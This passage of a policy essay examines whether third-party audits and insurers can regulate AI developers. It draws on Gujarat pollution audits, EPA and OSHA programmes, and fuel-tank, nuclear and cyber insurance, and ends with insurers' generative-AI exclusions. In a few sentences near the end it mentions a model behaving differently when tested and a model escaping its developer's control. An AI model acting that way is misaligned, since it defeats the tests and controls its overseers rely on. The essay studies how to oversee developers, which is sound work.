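Professional underwriters may well be more suspicious than people in a laboratory, but they could wait decades for feedback about AI accidents. In the unravelling example, five developers have fair premiums from $2 million to $10 million, and inspections are free. If an insurer charges $7 million to any developer that refuses inspection, when it ought to charge $10 million, the two riskiest refuse, and the insurer collects $14 million a year from them against expected losses of $18 million. If an accident costs $500 million, their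 yearly chances of one are 1.6% and 2%. The insurer then has about a 70% chance of going ten years without a claim from either, by which time it will have collected $140 million and will probably think its prices are fine.

The audit experiment in Gujarat provides some indirect evidence about what silence means outside a laboratory. Roughly 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, despite the threat to their water and power. Some had closed or changed their products, and the board had earlier judged others exempt. But Duflo and colleagues suspect that the dirtiest plants under the ordinary rules were especially likely to stay silent. Among plants that filed reports, the difference in pollution between the two groups was smaller and no longer statistically significant, as one would expect if some of the worst plants under the ordinary rules had dropped out of the comparison.

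Stricter auditors didn't noticeably increase the number of plants that filed no report. Under the reformed rules, 70% of plants filed a report in each year, compared with 74% in the first year and 64% in the second under the ordinary rules. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring for compulsory audits, but much less so for a voluntary scheme, where a company that doesn't want an honest auditor can decline.

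### From factories to AI developers

An AI developer that hires its own auditor is in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat that hires its own. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits, and they knew of none in which the audited company didn't hire the auditor. They studied only one such market, but the incentive they describe doesn't depend on what the auditor is measuring. Gujarat's ordinary system also shows that auditors can be licensed, qualified and rotated and still pass most bad readings.

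The details of the reform would have to change for AI. A team can learn what it needs about a textile plant in a day, but an auditor might need weeks to understand how a frontier developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where the auditor has a lot to learn about each client. Longer assignments give the two sides more time to become friendly, but an auditor has less reason to please a client that can't choose to rehire it. Duflo and colleagues also think auditors in a market with few firms have more of a reputation to protect, but they add that American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator watching.

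Back-checks would be easier for AI in one way, because a second auditor could run the same tests on a stored copy of the same model. A factory's emissions vary from week to week, so two honest auditors can get different readings. With so few frontier developers, though, repeating part of every audit would be more informative than repeating a random 20% of audits in full.

Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings agreed with a second set of measurements, which worked because the auditors and the people checking them knew how to measure pollution. Two AI auditors who relied on the same weak test would agree and could both be wrong. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever employs the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI,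 a regulator could plant a known flaw in a test copy of a model and pay auditors who find it.

The effect sizes don't carry over to AI nearly as well. Researchers could detect a 9% fall in injuries because dangerous workplaces have so many of them, but AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to detect a similar fall in their probability by counting them. OSHA's method of targeting inspections has the same limitation, since there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to predict the next one.

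An honest report makes a company safer only if somebody acts on it. The factories that cleaned up were those with the most to fear from the board. A developer that doesn't expect a bad audit to lead to penalties, higher premiums or lost customers has little reason to fix what the auditor finds.

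## Private inspection programmes outside AI

The proposal to let insurers' inspectors check chemical plants had one direct trial. In 1999 and 2000, outside auditors visited 21 facilities in Delaware and Pennsylvania to test whether such auditors could judge compliance with the EPA's accident rules. Larger programmes have used parts of the proposal, such as outside auditors or an exemption from routine inspection, but not its insurance discounts.

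### The Delaware and Pennsylvania pilots

After a two-day training course, the auditors first visited sites in Delaware, which already had an accident law much like the federal one. The next year they visited sites in Pennsylvania, which had no such law, so the organisers could see whether firms new to this kind of rule were harder to audit. The sites chlorinated water or used ammonia for refrigeration. Insurance company staff made more than half of the visits.

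The organisers wanted to know whether outsiders could carry out a full audit, and whether they would be as rigorous as government inspectors. They also asked what training and experience an auditor needs, how long an audit takes and whether facilities would find it useful. Collins and colleagues reported that outsiders could carry out the audits "with adequate rigor", that the lack of a state law made little difference, and that facilities liked them.

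The question needed a more specific answer than "adequate". The EPA planned to check the outside auditors' work in Pennsylvania by sending its own inspectors on separate audits, according to EPA's *Risk Management Plan (RMP) Audit Program* (2000). That was the right test, but Collins and colleagues don't report how many faults the outside auditors missed, which a regulator needs to know to decide how often to re-inspect. Even if the auditors had missed none, there would have been a lot of doubt about their reliability. Suppose 7 of the 21 sites had serious faults and the auditors caught all 7. Auditors who normally pass one bad site in three would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 7.

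The audits were also longer than those insurers would normally do. Some reports on simple sites exceeded 100 pages, and Collins and colleagues thought the format might be too extensive for regular use. Shorter audits would be cheaper, but the finding about rigour applies to the long ones.

The pilots were far too small to show whether audits prevent accidents. The EPA (2017) later counted about 150 reportable accidents a year (those causing death, injury or significant damage) among some 12,000 sites. At that rate, 21 sites would have about one accident every four years. A trial would need roughly 3,700 audited sites and as many unaudited ones to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of the accident rate within a year.

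The pilots also did not test Kunreuther's three claims, about discounts, refusals and targeting. The organisers did not check whether insurers would cut premiums after a good report, or whether the government would move its inspections to sites that stayed out. They could learn little about unwilling firms, because the auditors needed each site's active cooperation to finish their interviews.

Collins and colleagues, who were arguing for the scheme, wrote that the pilots "conclusively demonstrated" their findings, but 21 sites are too few to be conclusive. The pilots do make it plausible that a competent insurance inspector can learn in two days to audit a simple, familiar kind of plant, but AI developers are complex and unfamiliar.

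### Outside audits in the EPA's accident rules

Since 1996 the EPA has required most plants under its accident-prevention rules to audit themselves every three years. A plant can use its own staff, as long as at least one of them knows the process. The agency discussed outside auditors as early as 1995 but didn't require them until 2017, and it has changed its position repeatedly since then.

| Rule | Plants that must hire an outside auditor |
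|---|---|
| 2017 | Those with a reportable accident, or with conditions that a regulator thinks could cause one |
| 2019 | None |
| 2024 | Much the same as in 2017 |
| 2026 proposal, option 1 | None |
| 2026 proposal, option 2 | Those with two reportable accidents in five years; the requirement ends after ten years |

These rules use outside auditors in almost the opposite way to the original scheme, which relied on safe plants to volunteer. The 2017 rule required private audits at plants that had just had an accident, and offered neither a discount nor relief from government inspection.

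The EPA argued in 2017 that a plant with a recent accident had probably missed something in its own audits. Industry groups replied that the agency should use its existing enforcement powers, that it was getting around the limits Congress had set on its enforcement budget, and that another audit would distract plants from investigating the accident. The EPA answered that the audits weren't enforcement and didn't replace inspections. A plant could reject a finding for a good reason and didn't have to send the report to the regulator automatically. The agency expected accidents to bring fewer than 2% of plants under the rule each year.

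Companies also worried about trade secrets and lawsuits. The EPA thought contracts could protect the secrets, but it didn't accept that attorney-client privilege could keep the reports confidential, because the auditor is supposed to be independent of the company. It left that question to the courts. It also decided against approving or accrediting auditors, because it thought this would take too long and cost too much for so few plants. So a plant would choose and pay its own auditor, as factories did under the ordinary rules in Gujarat.

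EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) withdrew the audits before any plant had to comply. When EPA proposed the withdrawal, it cited a panel on small businesses that OSHA had convened. The panel wanted further study of whether the audits were needed and whether there were enough independent auditors who understood the processes.

The EPA (2024) brought the audits back and required them after a single accident. It had first proposed requiring them after two accidents in five years, or after one at some refineries and chemical plants, but decided that neighbours shouldn't have to live through a second accident before an outsider inspected the plant. The rule barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for two years, gave the company 90 days to respond to each finding, and required the results to go to a committee of its board. Primatech, a process-safety firm,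 noted that companies also had to explain in their risk management plans why they had turned down any recommendation. Plants have until May 2027 to comply.

The case for withdrawing the outside audit requirement again rests mainly on missing evidence. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the EPA accepts that some plants audit themselves badly, but says it has no figures showing that outside audits would improve compliance. It also cites the uncertainty that its own changes of position have caused companies, though another reversal seems unlikely to reduce it. The figures are missing partly because no plant has yet had to meet the requirement, even though the EPA has written it twice.

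The Union of Concerned Scientists' *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* objects to an EPA official's repeated requests that the group prove the 2024 rule should stay. Much of the dispute is about who has to prove what. The rule fails if it needs firm evidence that audits prevent accidents, but it does much better if a plausible benefit at a modest cost is enough.

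The EPA estimates that dropping the audits would save companies about $7.5 million a year. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, written by opponents of the change, counts more than 2,800 incidents since 2004 and $6.74 billion in property damage, an average of about $2.4 million per incident. At that average, the audits would cover their cost by preventing about three incidents a year, without counting deaths and injuries. However, a few huge explosions may account for much of that average, and nobody knows whether audits prevent those.

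The agency also says that it can't predict which plants will have a second accident. This is true of individual plants, but its own figures show that past accidents help predict later ones. Of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35% had another within ten years. Between 2014 and 2023, 757 plants had at least one accident, or roughly 6% of the 12,000 that the EPA counted in 2017. Large, complicated plants probably account for some of this difference, but a regulator should still want those plants inspected.

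Option 2 would keep the audits for ten years while the EPA collects data, partly by comparing each plant's accidents before and after its audit. That comparison would make the audits look more effective than they are, because plants would qualify after an unusually bad five years and many would improve anyway. The EPA could test the audits more fairly by choosing at random which qualifying plants to audit first. But only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023, so even a well-designed test would probably detect only a large effect.

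The EPA would also drop the two-year ban on auditors joining the company they audited, because the ban shrinks an already small pool of experts and the agency has no data showing that it prevents accidents. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). In late September, Earthjustice still described the changes as a proposal.

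Whatever happens to the rule, the EPA plans to keep using outside audits in settlements with companies that break the law. It says audits have clearly helped in those settlements. Harcros Chemicals, which ran 31 facilities in 19 states, told the agency that some of them were probably in violation. Independent auditors then examined three facilities as a starting point for a settlement and found deficiencies, according to EHS Daily Advisor. In such cases the government already knows that something is wrong and can punish a company that ignores the findings.

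### Workplaces excused from routine inspection

OSHA has run the Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982. Approved workplaces are exempt from programmed inspections, which OSHA plans in advance, but the agency still investigates deaths. OSHA staff approve the sites, so VPP is a test of exempting workplaces from inspections, not of using private inspectors.

To join OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP), a site has to show that it has an exemplary safety programme, an injury and illness rate below its industry's average, and no enforcement case under way. Senator Murray's office listed these conditions in a critical press release in 2009 and added that VPP had more than doubled in five years to 2,174 sites. OSHA re-evaluates sites every three to five years.

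The exemption frees little of OSHA's time. VPP sites employed about 885,000 of the 112 million workers under OSHA's protection, or 0.8%. According to Safety News Alert's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient controls over Voluntary Protection Program*, the exemption covers inspections aimed at companies with above-average injury rates. A site with a low rate wouldn't have been targeted anyway. The exemption matters most once a site's record gets worse, which is when an inspection would be most useful.

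Even a worker's death didn't reliably lead OSHA to reconsider a site's VPP approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 30 VPP sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Its report, *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), criticised OSHA's oversight. The files held no record of what VPP staff had done after the deaths (Insurance Journal, 2009). Some sites had violations connected with the deaths, including one with seven serious violations, and some stayed in VPP although they no longer qualified. The deaths don't show that VPP sites were more dangerous than others, since that would take a comparison with similar sites outside the programme.

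The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found a similar problem four years later. About 13% of participants had stayed in the programme despite above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA’s VPP controls are insufficient*. OSHA's policy let sites with high injury rates remain for up to six years.

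The injury figures were unreliable. ISHN's *OSHA doesn't have sufficient control over VPP program* reports that 60% of the injury rates in a sample chosen by the inspectors differed by more than half from the underlying records. The inspectors didn't choose the sample at random, so the true share across VPP could be quite different. OSHA accepted the recommendations but maintained that most sites had exemplary safety systems. Most sites may well have had them, but OSHA could still have seriously failed to remove the sites that did not.

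Chance also makes injury rates a poor basis for admitting or removing small sites. If an industry averages 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, a site with 50 workers and average risk would have 6 in three years, on average. A site that is 50% more dangerous would average 9, but has about a 12% chance of having 5 or fewer and looking safer than average. A site that is 25% safer would average 4.5, but has about a 17% chance of having 7 or more and looking more dangerous than average. Some of the sites the Inspector General criticised may have been unlucky. A citation for a serious violation is better evidence against a site, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone happened to get hurt.

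Sites needed a low injury rate to join VPP, so their low rates aren't evidence that the programme works. Managers who already care about safety are also more likely to apply. To measure VPP's own effect, OSHA would have to compare approved sites with similar ones that wanted to join but hadn't yet been approved. After an earlier GAO recommendation, OSHA hired a consulting firm to study the programme's effects, but GAO judged the results unreliable because of design flaws and a low response rate. OSHA had no other evaluation planned.

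Insurers' own success stories have the same weakness. Collins and colleagues say that insurers' safety advice cut the frequency of accidents by up to 40% over two years among customers willing to make improvements. The 40% is the best case, and the figure excludes customers who ignored the advice. The willing customers might also have improved without it.

Random inspections reduced injuries in California. If they do so even at well-run workplaces, exempting those workplaces also gives up part of that benefit.

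### Which auditors report fewer violations

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often send private auditors to check working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations in four situations:

- a member of the team had audited the same factory before
- the team had less experience or less training
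- everyone on the team was a man
- the factory paid for the audit, instead of the company buying its goods

The sample is far larger than those in the chemical pilots, so these patterns are unlikely to be due to chance. But the study counts only the violations that auditors reported, and a short list can mean either a lenient auditor or a clean factory. Suppose auditors report 8 violations on average when the factory pays and 10 when the buyer pays. Auditors might overlook a fifth of the violations when the factory is their client, or factories that pay for their own audits might have a fifth fewer violations, because a factory with little to hide is more willing to pay. A statistical analysis can adjust for differences that researchers have measured, such as location, but not for everything a manager knows about the factory.

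Differences between factories are less likely to explain why less trained and less experienced teams report fewer violations, since it isn't obvious why cleaner factories would get those teams. Audit firms could be sending their best people where they expect trouble, but the simpler explanation is that novices miss violations.

On payment, the Gujarat experiment makes leniency the more likely explanation, although the experiment also changed other things. Two quite different methods support this explanation.

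The supply-chain study found that auditors report less when they return to the same factory, and that experienced auditors report more. This suggests moving experienced auditors from company to company, which is practical with thousands of factories and many auditors. It would be harder in AI because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor who could never return to the same company would soon have none left to audit. Changing some of the team each time would be a reasonable compromise, although the study didn't test it.

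## How insurers handled risk in other hazardous industries

Because insurers pay for their customers' accidents, they have an incentive to choose customers and set prices carefully. Those that covered underground fuel tanks, nuclear power plants and computer networks acted on this incentive in very different ways. For each industry, the main questions are whether insurers charged riskier customers more, inspected them, made them change their practices and reduced losses.

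### Underground fuel tanks

Steel tanks under petrol stations rust, and the fuel that leaks out can contaminate drinking water. In 1988 the EPA began requiring tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds that paid for clean-ups mostly out of fuel taxes. Such funds typically charged owners about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or old bare steel.

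By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain why compulsory insurance might work better here than other methods. Fines don't deter a small station that would go bankrupt rather than pay. Safety rules don't help much if an agency can't visit every station, but the agency can easily check whether a station has a policy. Insurance reduced leaks in their study, to about 65% of the number expected without the switch, according to R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*. The real contrast is between private insurance and state clean-up funds. The institute presents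 the result as a win for private insurers over state inspectors, but Michigan was still inspecting 30% to 40% of its sites a year, about the same share as Illinois.

In a companion study, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) followed about 236,000 tanks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

| Leaks a year per 100 sites | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
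| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. That comes to roughly 400 leaks a year, or more than 3,000 over eight years, and about $400 million in clean-up costs. This estimate assumes Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same amount as Illinois's. If it would have fallen by the same percentage instead, the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks.

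Insurers set premiums by a tank's age, material, construction and leak history. In 2004 Zurich, a large insurer, charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. By the study's estimates, replacing three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year early would cost a station's owner about $2,700, mostly in interest, but save about $3,300 in premiums, a saving that a state fund did not offer.

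Insurers could set these prices without inspecting much, because most of the relevant facts were on record. They also turned some customers away. In 1997, one of three insurers wouldn't cover a typical 1975 steel system with no protection against rust, and another charged $5,610 for it, about four times its price for a new system. Older tanks had until the end of 1998 to meet federal standards on rust. The number of open sites in Illinois dropped sharply in 1999, while Michigan had no such drop, apparently because insurers had already pushed its substandard sites to close or upgrade before the deadline.

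Owners with private insurance might also have hidden more leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues had no direct data on hidden leaks, but they doubt this happened because the fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day and buyers usually tested a site before paying for it.

Michigan also started with older tanks, so it had more room to reduce leaks. About half of its extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. Those sites cut their total number of tanks by 16%, and the number over 20 years old stayed level, while in Illinois that number rose by 31%. This fits the insurance explanation well. The other half came from sites that closed, where the evidence for that explanation is weaker. Before the switch, the Michigan sites that eventually closed were leaking about 70% more often than those in Illinois,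 so closing them would have helped Michigan more in any case. Higher premiums may have made them close sooner.

Of the three states, only Michigan changed its system, so something else that happened there around 1995 could account for part of the result. Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds to new claims.

The study is good evidence that risk-based premiums work better than flat, subsidised ones when everyone must have cover. It doesn't compare insured stations with uninsured ones that had to pay for their own leaks, so it can't show that insurance made owners more careful than liability alone would have.

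### Nuclear power

Insurers began covering American reactors with no accident record to guide them. According to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created insurance pools to cover the reactors. In a pool, several insurers share each risk so that a disaster won't ruin any one of them. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which covers harm to third parties, works this way.

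Congress added a second layer in 1975. If an accident costs more than the first layer covers, every plant operator in the country has to contribute, including those with perfect records. For example, if there are 100 reactors and an accident exceeds the first layer by $5 billion, an equal split comes to $50 million per reactor.

This gives operators a reason to watch each other, but it may not be enough. Suppose a programme of mutual inspections costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 1% to 0.5%. It saves the industry $25 million a year on average, but only $250,000 per reactor, so no operator would pay for it alone. If they all split the cost, each pays $200,000 and gains $50,000 a year on average. They still have to organise, and Trout points out that they created no effective body to police themselves until after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile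 Island plant in Pennsylvania.

Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades operators and recommends changes. They also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to cover and what to charge. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also inspects plants, and adjusts each plant's premium according to an engineering rating.

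Premiums therefore followed safety to some extent, but they were probably not the strongest influence on operators. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to revoke licences. According to Trout, INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the commission.

Operators' shared interest in their reputation can also lead them to hide problems. After the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the companies abruptly did so.

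Insurers seem to have judged the overall level of risk well. In the 1970s they put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor each year, whereas a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. With 100 reactors, the first figure implies an incident every four years and the second every 200 years. Trout says the insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly the right size. That is impressive for a new technology, but estimating the average risk well doesn't show that insurers could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

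The number of critical safety incidents has since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. Their contribution is hard to establish, because regulation, management and training also changed, and there are no similar uninsured plants for comparison. ANI was already insuring operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout concedes that this supports the sceptics, but he also takes it as a sign that mutuals do better than ordinary insurers. One accident is weak evidence for that, because it led to changes across the whole industry at the time the mutual appeared.

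### Cyber insurance

California passed a law in 2002 that required companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims began to sue, and insurers began selling cover for the legal costs. By 2012 the Department of Homeland Security was asking experts how to expand this market. The department hoped insurers would use claims to learn which security measures worked, offer discounts for them and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could.

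Cyber insurers mostly sent customers long questionnaires, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). They asked, for example, whether a company encrypted its data or used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company could truthfully answer yes after encrypting its data badly, or after leaving some old accounts with only a password. Because insurers could learn so little about a company's security from the answers, most based premiums on its revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security could expect to pay about as much as a careless one of the same size.

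Insurers could have sent technical experts to test customers' systems, but competition discouraged it. Suppose a proper test costs $20,000 and the premium is $50,000. A rival that relies on a questionnaire can charge much less and spares the customer the disruption. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and how insurers complied to avoid losing business.

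Insurers also had weak data on cyberattacks. Companies had to report thefts of personal data but could usually keep other attacks secret, which is why most early policies covered only data breaches. Attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a poor guide to the next year's.

Even insurers' own claims files often left out which defences the victim had. Insurers supplied lawyers to oversee investigations, and the lawyers sometimes didn't want anyone to record such facts in case a plaintiff obtained them. Trout, who is more hopeful about insurers, agrees that lawyers have at times kept investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. The secrecy may have saved money in court, but it made the next attack harder to prevent and left insurers advising customers without good evidence of which security measures worked best.

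In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until it pays) rose far more than insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Such increases make an insurer solvent again, but they reward careful customers only if careless ones pay more.

Trout reports that insurers' practices have improved recently. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, partly through deals with cloud companies, and broadly agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. But in 2025 Schwarcz and Wolff found many insurers still relying on questionnaires, so the newer methods probably haven't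 replaced them everywhere.

Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable and that claims are well under control relative to premiums. Insurers therefore charge enough overall, but their customers may be no safer. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays out $90 million in claims, doubling its premiums lowers claims from 90% of premiums to 45% even if every attack still happens. Showing that insurers reduced losses would require comparing attacks on customers with and without the new requirements.

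### Can insurers act as regulators?

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. A government agency has to decide whether to require a precaution of everyone. An insurer only has to work out how much the precaution lowers expected losses and offer a matching discount. Customers will then take the precaution if it costs them less than the discount. Fuel tank insurance worked much like this.

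Insurers can also encourage precautions that benefit people other than the buyer. In a shorter version of the article that the Cato Institute published, Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of a hidden tracker for stolen cars. It deters thieves from stealing other cars too, since they can't tell which ones have it. A single owner gains nothing from this wider deterrence, but an insurer that covers thousands of cars does, and insurers often cut premiums by 20% for owners who install a tracker.

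The best-known critics of the claim that insurers act as regulators are the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. Trout calls this claim the "regulation thesis", a name taken from their 2022 article. Their main objection is that discounts and inspections may only make up for the moral hazard that a policy creates, in which case insurers have limited the damage they caused but not reduced risk below what it would be without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz apply the same reasoning to deductibles, which they regard as simply the uninsured part of a loss.

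By this standard, the tank study doesn't settle the dispute, because its comparison group had subsidised state cover, which also created plenty of moral hazard. The objection is weaker for a small station that would go bankrupt after a bad leak, because liability alone gave it little reason to be careful.

Insurers' record of reducing risk elsewhere is mixed. Workers' compensation insurers have long raised premiums for employers with more injuries, and Ben-Shahar and Logue cite evidence that this made workplaces safer, especially at large firms. But Trout also lists studies in which insurers did little good. Insurers of company directors often failed to take steps that would limit corporate wrongdoing, and those covering employers against discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits rather than on treating workers fairly.

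*The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further, arguing that the industry as a whole needs risk in order to have something to sell, even though each insurer wants its own customers to have fewer accidents. It mentions claims that insurers have tried to hold back self-driving cars. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this argument. The argument would in any case apply less to a mutual insurer, because its customers own it and pay for the accidents.

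Insurers can also pay for testing without doing it themselves, although the arrangement may not last. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because a faulty toaster endangers the people who buy it, so they want a mark they can trust. Many victims of an AI accident would have bought nothing from the developer, so the same pressure would be weaker. A toaster fire can also spread to the neighbours, so the contrast isn't quite that sharp, but it is a good reason not to assume that an AI certifier paid by developers would stay as strict.

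### Whether insurers can price AI risk

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems as cyber insurance. They predict that insurers, with few reported incidents to learn from and little in-house skill to assess developers, will set premiums by company size and industry. Insurers may also hire lawyers or demand token safeguards that reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to study. For most other AI risks, they want governments to require developers to report incidents and carry out tests and audits.

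They admit that regulators will find it just as hard to know which safeguards work. But unlike an insurer, a regulator can require every company to report, and it doesn't lose customers by asking hard questions.

Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss record and that AI is in one way easier to study than nuclear power was. An insurer can cheaply attack a working AI system to find its weaknesses (red-teaming), but it can't do that to a reactor. Red-teaming helps most with failures that a test can provoke, and less with a model that behaves differently when someone is testing it or with harm that builds up over months and across many users.

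Trout also replies that even crude premiums give a developer some reason to expand more slowly. Schwarcz and Wolff focus mainly on how carefully a developer works, and Trout on how much risky work it does, so both could be right.

A crude premium, such as a fixed percentage of revenue, does little to restrain a developer unless it is high. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue and pays 0.5% of it for insurance. Doubling its revenue would add $50 million to its premium, which is too little to deter it from earning another $10 billion. A premium of 10% might lead it to drop or delay its least profitable products. But insurers would charge that much only if they expected to pay very large claims, and they limit their claims by limiting how much cover they sell.

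Revenue is also a poor measure of how dangerous some activities are. A developer that trains a much more capable model and uses it only internally earns nothing from it directly, so a premium based on revenue wouldn't rise, even though someone could steal the model or it could escape the company's control. Weil suggests basing premiums on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer releases its models, and charging more where a system is hard to evaluate. Counting computing power would at least make bigger training runs more expensive to insure, even if insurers can't tell how carefully the developer conducts them.

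Supporters of insurance disagree about its effect on catastrophic risk. Trout thinks that insurers with a lot to lose put the most effort into rare, very large losses, because they can't wait to learn from claims. Weil expects extreme risks to have little effect on premiums, because such a loss would bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer. An insurer that sells a developer a $1 billion policy loses $1 billion whether an accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion. It has good reason to prevent either accident, as Trout says, but no reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. Weil answers that the same precautions often work against both, such as guarding models against theft and containing them during tests. Where different precautions are needed, the insurer will favour those against the smaller, more likely accident.

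### Which industry AI most resembles

| | Fuel tanks | Nuclear power | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did premiums follow individual risk? | Yes, closely | Partly | Mostly no; by revenue and industry |
| Did insurers inspect? | Little need to | Yes, and through INPO | Mostly questionnaires, later scans |
| Did they demand changes? | Mainly through price and refusals | Yes, with peer pressure | A few standard controls |
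| Did they reduce losses? | Probably, by a fifth or more | Possibly; no comparison group | Little evidence |

AI risk is most like cyber risk in how hard it is to measure. Companies can often keep incidents quiet, the technology changes quickly, and many customers depend on the same few suppliers, so one fault could produce many claims at once. Unlike cyber incidents, which nearly always involve an attacker who adapts, many AI failures are accidents. That could make AI losses easier to predict, but Schwarcz and Wolff think the pace of change will cancel most of this advantage.

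Frontier developers are more like nuclear operators in that they are few enough for an insurer to study each one closely, and one company's disaster could turn the public against them all. But the nuclear industry's methods would be harder to copy, because AI developers compete fiercely and would have to avoid breaking antitrust law when sharing information. Trout sees a possible start in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but says it has a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. Nuclear operators also built INPO only after a serious accident, when a strong federal regulator was already in place.

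Fuel tanks provide the best evidence that premiums can reduce accidents, but they are the least like frontier AI. Tank insurers could look up a tank's age and material, and they knew that a double-walled tank hardly ever rusts through. Nobody has a comparable list of facts that predict whether a frontier model will cause a catastrophe, or a fix known to work as well as a double wall. The closest match in AI is probably a narrow product that thousands of customers use in the same way, and that fails often and visibly enough for an insurer to learn which versions cause the most claims.

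## How insurers treat AI risk today

Until 2026, few business insurance policies mentioned AI. If a company's AI tool hurt someone or gave a customer bad advice, its ordinary liability policy would probably have paid, because the policy didn't exclude AI. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). The insurer takes on a risk it hasn't examined, and a company pays no less for using AI carefully.

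Many large insurers have since obtained permission to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies, while a few specialists now sell policies written for those risks.

### What the exclusions remove

Most American insurers build their general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 they have been able to add any of three exclusions for generative AI, which Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes:

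- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and finished work.

The exclusions apply to any harm "arising out of" generative AI. If a contractor uses AI only for one cost estimate, and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

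The definition of generative AI is broad too. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses". The word "responses" could cover much more than chatbots. Lyons gives the example of a camera system on a production line that wrongly passes a run of defective parts. A court might treat each "pass" as a response, even though the system writes no text. As of July, no major case had tested the wording.

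W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors, professional advisers and managers of employee benefit plans. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A plaintiff might therefore trigger the exclusion just by alleging that AI played a part. It also applies when the policyholder fails to notice that someone else's work came from AI, according to Insurance Journal.

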